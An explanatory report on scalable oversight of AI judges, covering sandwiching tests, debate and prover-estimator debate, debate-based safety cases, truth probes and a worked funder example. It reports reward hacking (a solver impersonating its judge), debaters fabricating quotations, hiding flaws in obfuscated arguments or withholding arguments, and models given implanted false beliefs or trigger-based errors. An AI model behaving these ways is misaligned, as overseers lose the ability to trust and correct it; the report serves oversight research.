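To find out whether a procedure for human review works, a tester can try it on questions that experts can answer and hide their answers from everyone involved. Researchers call this sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The funder could run such a test as follows:

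1. Choose questions that neither the staff nor the judge can answer reliably alone.
2. Record the right answers and withhold them.
3. Have the staff answer some questions unaided and others with the judge's help, under the procedure.
4. Compare the staff, the judge and the assisted staff with the withheld answers.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes measuring the gap between a system's performance under non-expert supervision and its performance under expert supervision. Suppose the funder's staff are right 60% of the time on their own and 80% with assistance, while specialists are right 90% of the time. The procedure has then closed 20 points of the 30-point gap between staff and specialists. But if the judge alone is right 75% of the time, the staff have added only 5 points to what the funder would get by accepting all of the judge's verdicts.

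The funder should withhold the results of its 300 repeated findings instead of withholding expert opinions. It also has to exclude staff who have read about those results.

Anthropic ran an early version of this experiment in 2022, with exam questions from MMLU and questions about long stories. Participants who could talk to an AI assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone. The researchers encouraged participants to ask the assistant for quotations and for arguments on each side. They also advised resetting the conversation from time to time, because after one mistake the assistant tended to give later answers that were consistent with it.

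### Specialists who can say only what the answer is not

Suppose the funder also asks the judge to name the main fault in each finding it doubts, from a list of five: the measurements, the choice of participants, the statistics, errors in the data, or a result that depends on the setting. No specialist can weigh all five, but a statistician can often say that the statistics are not the main problem. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure accuracy from such exclusions:

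1. For each finding, pick one of the five specialists at random and ask whether the main fault lies in that person's field.
2. If the specialist says yes, record an ordinary label.
3. If the specialist says no, record that option as excluded.
4. Count how often the judge chose the excluded option.

Because chance decides which specialist answers, the excluded option is equally likely to be any of the four wrong ones. A judge that chooses a wrong option therefore lands on the excluded one a quarter of the time. Its error rate is four times the rate at which it chose the excluded option, so

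accuracy = 1 − 4 × (rate at which the judge chose the excluded option).

If the judge chose the excluded option for 40 of 500 findings (8%), its accuracy is 1 − 0.32 = 68%, and people can calculate this without knowing the right answer to any of the findings.

Exclusions give less precise estimates than ordinary labels. With 500 exclusions, the margin of error is between 9 and 10 points either way, compared with about 4 points for 500 ordinary labels. With K options and an accuracy of A, matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many exclusions, or about 5.4 times as many here. Many more are needed when the list of options is long or the judge is inaccurate. In a test that sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, the estimated accuracy was 11% from exclusions, with a standard error of 16 points, and 19% from ordinary labels.

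The formula also depends on choosing the specialist at random. If specialists instead volunteer to exclude whichever option looks most absurd to them, the judge will probably avoid that option too. It might choose the excluded option only 2% of the time, and the formula would then estimate its accuracy at 92% when it is actually 68%. Mistaken exclusions lower the estimate, which falls from 68% to about 61% if 3% of the excluded options are right.

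Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' answers from known labels, so their experiments test the arithmetic but not whether real specialists exclude options correctly. On summaries of medical papers, exclusions alone gave 68.8% and ordinary labels 70.4%. The method needs a fixed list of options with exactly one right answer. It can't save effort on the funder's original yes-or-no question, because ruling out "no" already gives the answer.

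### Dividing cases between people and AI

People who are less accurate than an AI overall may still be more accurate on cases that are hard for the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. High-quality raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. People recruited online judged the same sentences.

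The researchers accepted the AI's answer when its confidence was above 62% and used the people's majority vote on the other 280 sentences.

| Who decides | Accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI, with people on the uncertain sentences | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 84.5% | 91.3% |

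The overall gain is small because people decide only 15% of the cases. Raising accuracy on those cases by 11 points adds about 1.6 points to the total. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences.

They then compared nine ways of assisting people on the uncertain sentences. Showing only search results and selected quotations worked best, raising individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This helped people when the AI's verdict was right and did not measurably harm their accuracy when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made people less accurate than unaided reviewers when the AI was wrong, so there was no clear overall gain.

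The benefit of assistance disappeared with practice. In a later round, individual people working without assistance were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the rise to 91.3%, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep adapting the assistance as reviewers improve.

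The funder could send specialists the findings for which the judge's confidence is in the middle range. If these make up a fifth of the untested findings, as they do of the tested ones, there are 340. Reviewing them at twenty minutes each would take about 113 hours. The funder should first test the specialists on the 60 middle-range findings with known results. If they got 39 right, or 65%, the interval for their accuracy would run from 52% to 76%, so they might be barely better than a coin toss. The specialists should see the judge's sources before its verdict, if they see the verdict at all.

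### Confirmation bias and the gains from working with an assistant

In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues question how much the participants in Anthropic's 2022 experiment were overseeing the assistant. They reanalysed 399 conversations about MMLU questions and found that participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5 against 5.6), with accuracy highest among those who sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. People who reset the conversation were also less likely to be right.

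The gains might come from a simple strategy of answering the questions you know and accepting the assistant's answer on the rest. Suppose the funder's staff know the answer to 20% of questions and guess on the others, getting half of those right, so they score 60% alone. The judge is right on 75% of questions, both those the staff know and those they don't. With this strategy, the staff would score 80%, because they would be right on all of the 20% they know and on 75% of the other 80%. They would beat both their own score and the judge's without noticing any errors on questions they couldn't already answer. Their gain over the judge would disappear if the judge were right on every question they know.

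Conversation length is only indirect evidence for this explanation, since people may talk longer about harder questions. The pattern also did not appear in the questions about stories, where participants had no time to read the whole text and so could rarely know the answer beforehand.

Recchia and colleagues' main experiment gave people much more time. They recruited 106 British freelancers to each answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants stated their confidence, saw an answer from an old version of GPT-4, and then spent about twenty minutes researching it online. They knew the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received research suggestions that the model had written.

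The model alone was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they did no better than if they had accepted every answer from the model. On average, they became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many who found no evidence against an answer took that as support for it. One wrote that "more often than not, AI is correct". Poor suggestions were part of the problem. When the model was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

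Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple procedures on people without expertise, and that stronger procedures, such as longer debates, may work better. Their results still give the funder a standard. A review procedure should do better than automatically accepting the judge's verdicts on questions that the reviewers couldn't have answered alone.

### When review has become a formality

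Reviewers can follow every step of a procedure without really checking anything. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who evaluated AI answers often skimmed them or looked for keywords, and mentally filled the gaps in fluent ones. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people asked to oversee an AI that graded exams began by regrading every exam themselves, then realised they couldn't keep this up. Reviewers who can't redo all the work and have no other way to check it may approve whatever they see.

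The funder can look for several warning signs in its records:

- Reviewers almost never overrule the judge.
- They spend no longer on difficult findings than on easy ones.
- Their written reasons repeat the judge's.
- They give "found nothing against it" as a reason for approval, without saying where they looked.

Any of these could have an innocent explanation. A reviewer may approve everything because everything is right, for example. Planting errors can show whether the reviewer would catch a wrong answer. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled flawed solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, most with expert notes on what is wrong. They score separately whether a reviewer rejects a flawed solution and whether the reviewer finds the real flaw, since someone who rejects a sound-looking argument for the wrong reason may accept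 the next flawed one.

The funder can test its reviewers on mistakes the judge actually made. The judge was wrong on 36 of its 240 confident verdicts about repeated findings, and the funder can mix all 240 into the reviewers' ordinary work with the results hidden. Suppose reviewers reject 14 of the 36 wrong verdicts and 20 of the 204 right ones. Reversing every rejected verdict would correct 14 mistakes but introduce 20, lowering accuracy from 85% to 82.5%. However, 41% of the rejected verdicts would be wrong, compared with 11% of the others, so the funder should treat a rejection as a reason to investigate further.

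A verdict can be wrong without containing a visible mistake, because a repeat can fail by chance or for reasons nobody could have seen in the original paper. The funder should also plant some reports with a definite flaw, such as a quotation that doesn't appear in the cited source. If reviewers miss most of those flaws, the funder can learn almost nothing from their approval of other reports.

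## Breaking a question into parts that can be judged

People who know only part of an answer can contribute more if someone first breaks up the question. Several methods replace one question that nobody can judge with smaller ones that a person, a tool or an experiment can settle. For finding 17, a program could recompute the reported statistics, and a small pilot could test whether people get the same score when they take a questionnaire twice. The methods differ mainly in who picks the smaller questions.

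### Checking an answer claim by claim

The simplest method checks every factual claim that a program can recognise. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tested it on four models with 528 questions about chemicals and materials:

1. A program picks out each checkable claim, such as the molecular formula of a drug.
2. It compares the claim with reference databases and physical laws, starting with the cheapest check.
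3. If a claim fails, the program gives the model the correct value, and the model answers again.

Among the formulas that the models committed to, the share that were wrong fell from 22% to 4%. The gain depends on how many errors the program detects and how many of those the model then repairs. Leaving aside right answers that a false alarm spoils,

remaining error = original error × (1 − share detected × share repaired).

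For formulas, the program detected 82% of the errors and the models repaired 97% of those, so the equation predicts 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 4.5%.

The main obstacle to correcting errors is detecting them. Models that received the right value repaired 80% to 97% of their errors on every kind of claim, but the share of errors detected ranged from 19% to 94%. The program caught only 19% of wrong formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), and the error rate for those values fell only from 31% to 24%. Some errors went undetected for trivial reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, but the program caught almost none of these errors because it couldn't read the subscript characters in the formulas.

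The researchers also tried flagging any formation energy that varied when the model answered several times. This raised detection of wrong values to about 94% where the program could read them, but accuracy did not improve. The method could not supply a correct value to replace a wrong one, and for one model it also flagged 94% of the correct values.

A reference database can be misleading. The program flagged 116 values of one electronic property as errors, but 107 of them were correct laboratory measurements. They didn't match because the database held theoretical calculations, which tend to be lower.

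The share of checked claims that passed was a better guide to correctness than the model's stated confidence. The pass rate had an expected calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.139 for stated confidence, and recalibration with labels reduced it to 0.060. But an answer could still be wrong when its parts were correct. On 52 tasks that required a further step, such as calculating a mass from a formula, checking the parts left accuracy about the same (83% before, 80% after). The program had mostly flagged side remarks and never checked the final arithmetic. When Polat and colleagues added a check on the final quantity, accuracy rose to 90%.

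The funder can use the same approach on the judge's reports. Suppose 11 of the 12 checkable claims in the report on finding 17 pass. That doesn't mean the finding has a 92% chance of holding up, because no database contains the result of a repeat that nobody has run. The funder would have to use its 300 labelled findings to learn whether the judge's verdicts are more accurate when more of a report's claims pass.

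### How a debate comes down to one point

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In a debate, the judge is the person or weaker model who decides between the two AI systems. Suppose the funder appoints a statistician to judge whether the evidence for finding 17 is as strong as the original paper claims:

1. Debater A says that it is, because the sample was large, two experiments gave the same result, and the researchers had planned their analysis in advance.
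2. Debater B disputes only the last reason. It says that the researchers dropped 40 participants after seeing the data.
3. A replies that the published plan told them to drop people who failed the attention checks.
4. B replies that the plan covers only people who failed both checks, and that the researchers dropped everyone who failed either.
5. The statistician opens the plan and reads one sentence.

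If the sentence contains "both", B wins. The statistician doesn't need to know psychology or read the rest of the paper. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from software, where an argument over a large change to a program comes down to which version of a library is installed.

One sentence can decide the debate because B chose where to attack. A skilled opponent attacks the weakest reason, so if that reason survives, the others probably would too. UK AISI compares this to a game of Go, which follows only one of countless possible sequences of moves but still gives evidence about who is the better player. The dispute also narrows quickly. If each round halves the disputed part, ten rounds reduce a 1,000-step argument to one step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work as the minimum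 number of bits of the debate the judge must inspect, and finds that even complex questions need very few.

B's victory shows that one of A's reasons was false, but a repeat could still succeed. The funder should therefore word the debated claim so that resolving the disputed points would settle it.

### Whether lies are harder to defend than to expose

Debate depends on the assumption that lies are harder to defend than to expose. In the example, A had to protect one misleading claim with another, while B needed only one document to expose it. If that is typical, a debater's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth.

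UK AISI describes two ways the assumption could fail. First, a debater might use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument. In one part, "participants" could mean everyone recruited, and in another, only those who finished. A judge who sees only one part wouldn't notice, so some versions of debate include cross-examination to catch this. Second, there may be truths that an expert knows from long experience but can't prove step by step, and the honest debater would struggle to defend those.

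Recent experiments give some reason to doubt that discussion among AI models favors the right answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had panels of three copies of one model discuss a debate they had read. When the copy in the minority was right, it gave up its answer 25.8% of the time. When it was wrong, it adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models the pattern was reversed, at 18.7% and 25.8%. The copies followed instructions about what to believe, so the wrong ones may have held to their instructions more firmly, but being right still gave no automatic advantage.

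### Flaws that neither side can find

A more serious problem is the obfuscated argument, which both debaters know to be wrong although neither can find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the product isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

A dishonest debater can say that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and claim that none contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater can only guess which, with a 1 in 10 chance of being right. If the dishonest debater splits the chosen range into ten again, and then once more, the chance of guessing right every time is 1 in 1,000. The same could happen to the funder if a debater supported finding 17 with a long statistical model that contained one well-hidden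 mistake. Such arguments also arose unplanned in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

One reply is to make the debater write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any part. This keeps the debater from hiding flaws, but it brings back most of the work that debate was meant to avoid. For a large program, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

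Prover-estimator debate keeps the narrowing but no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely each of them is to be true.
3. The prover picks one whose probability it says is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches one that a person can judge.
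5. The prover earns a reward according to how far off the estimates were, provided it named the right direction.

In the prime number example, the estimator gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true and gives a 100% chance that one of them is false. These estimates are consistent. The prover can't find the factor either, so whichever range it picks, the estimate will probably be off by only 10 points. If it splits that range into ten again, the estimate will be off by about 1 point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

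Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can, on average, match any dishonest prover. The required power grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims at each level, so each level can have only a few claims.

The method also rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Two examples show the difference:

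- Two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to end that majority. A 25% chance of error in each could therefore be enough to overturn the claim with certainty, so ρ = 1/0.25 = 4.
- A proof has ten steps that must all be right. A 10% chance of error in each could be enough to make it certain that one is wrong, so ρ = 10.

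The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d + 1) for a debate d levels deep. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for the proof. Evidence for research findings is usually more like the drug example, because several independent observations support the same conclusion. An argument for finding 17 that depended on every link in a long chain would lose even if it were correct.

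These results are about idealised debaters. The paper's July 2026 revision fixes an error in the main theorem by defining stability differently. UK AISI still lists as open questions whether real debates are stable enough and whether trained debaters will produce obfuscated arguments as the theory predicts.

### Experiments with people and models as judges

Experiments from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker than today's. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) had better results when the debaters could read the text and the judge could not. Debate may have helped there mostly by showing the judge quotations from the hidden text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found in 2024 that, without such an information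 gap, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

The largest recent test with people used no hidden text. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, and each side had three turns of at most 100 words. In consultancy, the alternative to debate, other participants questioned a single model that argued for one answer. That answer was right half the time. The table also shows results with weaker models as judges.

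| Judge | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Small groups of people, by weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

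People improved significantly after a debate but not after hearing a single adviser. However, the debate group started from a lower level, and each condition had only about 100 people, so each percentage has a margin of about 10 points. After the debate, people were still wrong on more than 40% of claims. People were right more often when they were confident. In a larger sample of people who had read debates, 74% of answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right, compared with 61% of all answers.

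The model judges answered most questions correctly before debate, so there were fewer wrong answers for debate to correct and more right ones for it to change. Claude Sonnet 4's drop in accuracy after debate could be due to chance, but Gemma's is too large for that.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps to explain when debate works for model judges. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The judge could see the whole problem, and the critic could say what it thought. The researchers scored how well the judge recognised both right and wrong solutions, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Compared with a single adviser, the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other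 two. In one of those three, the gain shrank to 7 points with simpler instructions.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. In one of the pairs that didn't benefit, the judge checked solutions for itself in 67% to 82% of the cases it got right when working alone, but in only 16% to 31% once a critic joined in. A full debate with further rounds of argument did no better than one independent critique. With only five pairs, the two conditions are a well-supported guess.

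The funder can test for both conditions on its labelled findings. It can compare the critic's accuracy with the statistician's unaided accuracy, then look at the statistician's notes to see whether they record any checks.

Debate judges can also be persuaded by things other than the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), some debaters exploited known human biases. Two of the 8 judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies sided with a debater who exploited bias, compared with 119 of the other 188. Eight judges are too few to prove that this method protects a judge. Mentioning the bias gave no visible protection, since 8 of the 13 judges who did so still sided with the debater who exploited it.

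A debater can mislead even with true statements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate may establish the right claim while the framing of the evidence leads the judge to a conclusion that suits the debater. In finding 17, B could correctly show that the researchers broke their plan, yet leave the statistician thinking they committed fraud.

### Training models by debate

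Debate can also supply the rewards when developers train a model, but the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as models trained on human approval do. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested for this on hard mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model as both solver and critic. Its reward as solver was the share of the judge's votes that accepted its solution, and its reward as critic was the remaining share. The judge was a weaker model that stayed fixed during training. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

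Without a critic, the solver's rewards rose while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge remained about as accurate as before, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability matters when there are no labels, because nobody would know when to stop training to avoid the fall in accuracy.

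Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%). It reached 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between using no critic and rewarding correct answers.

The critic learned to attack nearly every solution, including correct ones, even when its instructions told it to confirm them. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. A rebuttal from the solver helped with the weaker judge but not with the stronger one. Kenton and colleagues think that models will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also warn that plausible but wrong arguments may be much harder to spot outside mathematics.

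Developers do not seem to rely on such methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

### Measuring how much a protocol favours the truth

A judge's accuracy can be a misleading measure of an oversight protocol. Suppose the funder believes whatever its AI says. If the AI is honest and right 90% of the time, this protocol scores 90%, but it would do nothing to stop a dishonest AI.

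Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. They run the protocol twice on each question, once with the AI arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one, and record how far the judge believes it each time. The agent score difference is

ln(belief when it argues for the truth) − ln(belief when it argues for the falsehood).

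If the judge gives 80% to the true answer and 60% to the false one, the score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 = 0.29. If a funder always believes the AI, it gives 100% both times, so its score is 0.

Their experiment used a version based on the Brier score, which equals twice the difference between the two beliefs. They tested 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The right-hand column converts their scores back into percentage points.

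| Protocol | Score (maximum 2) | Advantage of arguing for the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge alone, with no arguments | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Single adviser whom the judge can question | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

Debate scored highest, but it beat the judge alone by less than 10 points. The poor result for the single adviser suggests that talking with a persuasive AI made this judge easier to manipulate. It also means that when debate experiments use a single adviser as the comparison, as they usually do, a large gain may be only a small gain over giving the judge no help.

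The models are old and the problems are easy. The models argued for false answers because the researchers told them to, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might argue more convincingly. The funder could run the same test on its 300 labelled findings and look at the worst cases as well as the average, since an average can hide rare failures.

### Rejecting a wrong answer for the wrong reason

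Recchia and colleagues used the flawed solutions in *FindTheFlaws* to test AI models as reviewers. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at detecting whether a solution contained a flaw, but clearly worse at identifying the flaw.

The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program through faulty reasoning. The best model found the recorded fault in 40% of them. This is a problem for debate, because a debater that wins with a false objection learns to make more false objections. The statistician should record which point decided each debate, and the funder should have a second person check some of those points.

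### A safety argument based on debate

UK AISI has sketched how debate might support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The system in the sketch does AI research in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, then sends out a written report. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
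2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers at most a small, known fraction of the time.
3. The error rate stays that low in use, because the developer keeps debating and retraining on the system's new answers and actions.
4. That number of errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The first claim fails if the debaters withhold arguments. A model might hide a strong counterargument by never using it, and training can't reward an argument the model never tries. UK AISI calls for guarantees that the model has explored such arguments, but says nobody yet knows how to get those guarantees.

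The second claim needs stable arguments, a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and good human input, meaning that the people who judge the final points make few systematic errors. UK AISI suggests measuring human error in trial debates where the right answer is known, and expects good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case. Because people can't judge every debate, the sketch relies on a model that imitates their judgments, and the developer would also have to show that the imitation is accurate.

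The fourth claim holds only where serious harm would require many errors in combination. Suppose the system takes 200 actions in each run, 1% of them are wrong, and sabotaging a research report would take ten wrong actions. A run then has two wrong actions on average, and if errors are independent, fewer than one run in 10,000 has ten or more. But a system that took ten wrong actions in every fifth run and none in the others would have the same error rate. The sketch therefore includes resetting the data centre between runs, limiting what each run can do, and having a separately trained checker debate the report several times before anyone uses it.

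UK AISI says nobody could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. Training experiments at Google DeepMind showed that a critic can keep a weak judge's rewards useful for longer, which supports one part of the argument. The funder's decision is closer to the low-stakes setting that the sketch requires, because one programme built on a false finding wastes money but doesn't ruin the other 99.

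### Small questions on which experts still disagree

Breaking a question into parts works best when it leads to something that can be checked, such as a sentence in the published plan. Often it leads to a smaller question that still requires judgment. If the plan says to drop participants who "did not take the task seriously", the statistician has to decide whether failing one attention check counts, and another statistician might decide differently.

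Experts can disagree widely about such details. Recchia and colleagues asked programmers to explain what was wrong with the arguments that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and the explanations matched the recorded fault only 26% of the time. A single clinician named the recorded error in 34% of flawed answers to medical questions. Some of these experts had missed the error, but others may have seen a different fault or reasonably disagreed about which one mattered.

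The funder can measure how often this happens by giving the deciding point of each of, say, 100 debates to two specialists who don't know who won. If they disagree on 20, the outcome of those debates depended on which specialist was the judge. The funder should treat those 20 as undecided and return to the probability it had before each debate. Agreement on the other 80 is more useful, but two specialists with the same training may share a mistake, and several parts of one argument may be wrong for the same reason.

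## Gathering evidence about the judge itself

Checking arguments stops helping once specialists disagree about the deciding point. People then often rely on what they know about the source. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning may still accept the advice because the surgeon has the right training and nothing to gain from a needless operation.

The patient relies on the judge's competence, which is its ability to reach right answers, and on its good faith, which means trying to find the right answer and reporting what it found. A judge that lacks competence might sincerely give finding 17 an 80% chance of holding up when the evidence for it is poor, while one that lacks good faith might recognise the poor evidence and answer 80% anyway, because people tend to reward good news. A known-answer test measures competence and good faith together, and only on questions that somebody can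 check.

### Evaluating the answer and evaluating its source

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, someone can read it and try to follow its claims, or look into its peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it.

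Most real evaluations mix the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, and the alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, an employer's code review might catch innocent mistakes but miss bugs an employee deliberately hid. The review is still good enough if the employer has other reasons to think the employee isn't hiding any.

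The funder's statistician is in the same position as the employer. Twenty minutes may be enough to find a careless error in the judge's report, but not an error in a report optimised to pass a twenty-minute check. With a human colleague, the statistician would usually have years of evidence of honest effort. Carlsmith points out that such evidence is harder to get for an AI.

Evidence about an AI judge can come from studying how it behaves on questions of increasing difficulty, or from looking at its internal workings. If researchers could tell what an AI was trying to do, they would have strong evidence about whether to trust work they couldn't evaluate. An AI that deliberately misled its testers could spoil the behavioural evidence, and perhaps the internal evidence too. A judge that has learned to please its graders is also a bad source, even if it has no plan to deceive them.

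### Clymer's argument for deference

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* that people could reasonably defer to an AI on research they can't evaluate. The proposal has five steps:

1. Train AI systems to improve their beliefs as well as the best people can, by grading how they respond to evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties.
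2. Train them to report what they find as accurately as top human experts do.
3. Choose training questions on which the graders have no strong views, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal.
4. Keep everything written after 2020 out of the training data, then test whether the systems forecast later events better than people and rediscover important results.
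5. Put the question that matters, such as whether to release a new model, to a group of these systems trained under slightly different conditions.

The graders don't need to hold correct opinions at the start, as long as they can recognise when a system has taken a sensible step towards better ones. Clymer compares them to the sweepers in curling, who guide a stone that is already sliding in roughly the right direction.

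The main question is why an AI's judgment should stay reliable once people can no longer correct it. Clymer assumes that ability will carry over to harder questions, since a system whose ability didn't carry over would not yet be catastrophically dangerous. The system's reports must also be honest, and Clymer claims that truth-seeking will carry over too, provided that the system isn't seriously misaligned to begin with and doesn't become so as its work gets harder. A system that isn't seriously misaligned, in Clymer's sense, mostly does its job in earnest, as most people do. The systems might help by monitoring one another and correcting any that start to become misaligned.

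A system can keep some of its graders' biases and still deserve deference if it reaches better conclusions than people would have reached without it. Clymer concedes that a system aiming only at human approval could look just like a truth-seeking one during training, so developers need separate evidence that the system is not seriously misaligned.

Commenters on the post criticized that condition. One objected that many messy cases lie between an earnest AI and a conniving one. A system's goals might be unsettled or change with its surroundings, and any system trained to look well aligned will look well aligned. Clymer replied that people have the same faults, yet human institutions often improve over time. The critic answered that if told to solve a very hard problem, most groups of people would at some point decide to do something else. Another commenter thought that a capable AI could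 tell original research from work that people know how to grade, so its good conduct on the gradable work would be less reassuring.

Under this argument, the funder still needs the known-answer test in Step 4, because without it nobody would know whether the training had produced good researchers or merely plausible ones.

### Sincere answers that are wrong

An AI judge could meet all of Clymer's conditions for honesty and still repeat errors from the text it learned from, just as doctors for centuries bled patients because they sincerely believed it helped.

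Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, produced such errors on purpose. They had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and repeated this for 24 false claims.

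The trained models recited the claims and usually applied them in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Most of the plausible claims also held up when researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, and when a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, held up less well.

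Such a model could honestly say that it was reporting its real view of baking temperatures, so evidence that a model is honest doesn't protect against this kind of error. The funder's judge may hold mistaken beliefs about famous findings just as sincerely. But the artificial documents all agreed with one another, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such beliefs.

### Reading truth from a model's internal activity

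A truth probe tries to read from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a claim as true. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it turns every piece of the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually build a probe like this:

1. They give the model statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
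2. They record the activations at the end of each statement, at one chosen layer.
3. They find a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. For a new statement, they convert the weighted sum s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s). A sum of 2 gives 88%, and a sum of 0 gives 50%.

A probe might expose a gap between a judge's answer and what it internally represents as true. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes usually still recovered the correct answer from the model's activations. The funder could look for the same gap if its judge were an open model, or if the developer ran the probe for it.

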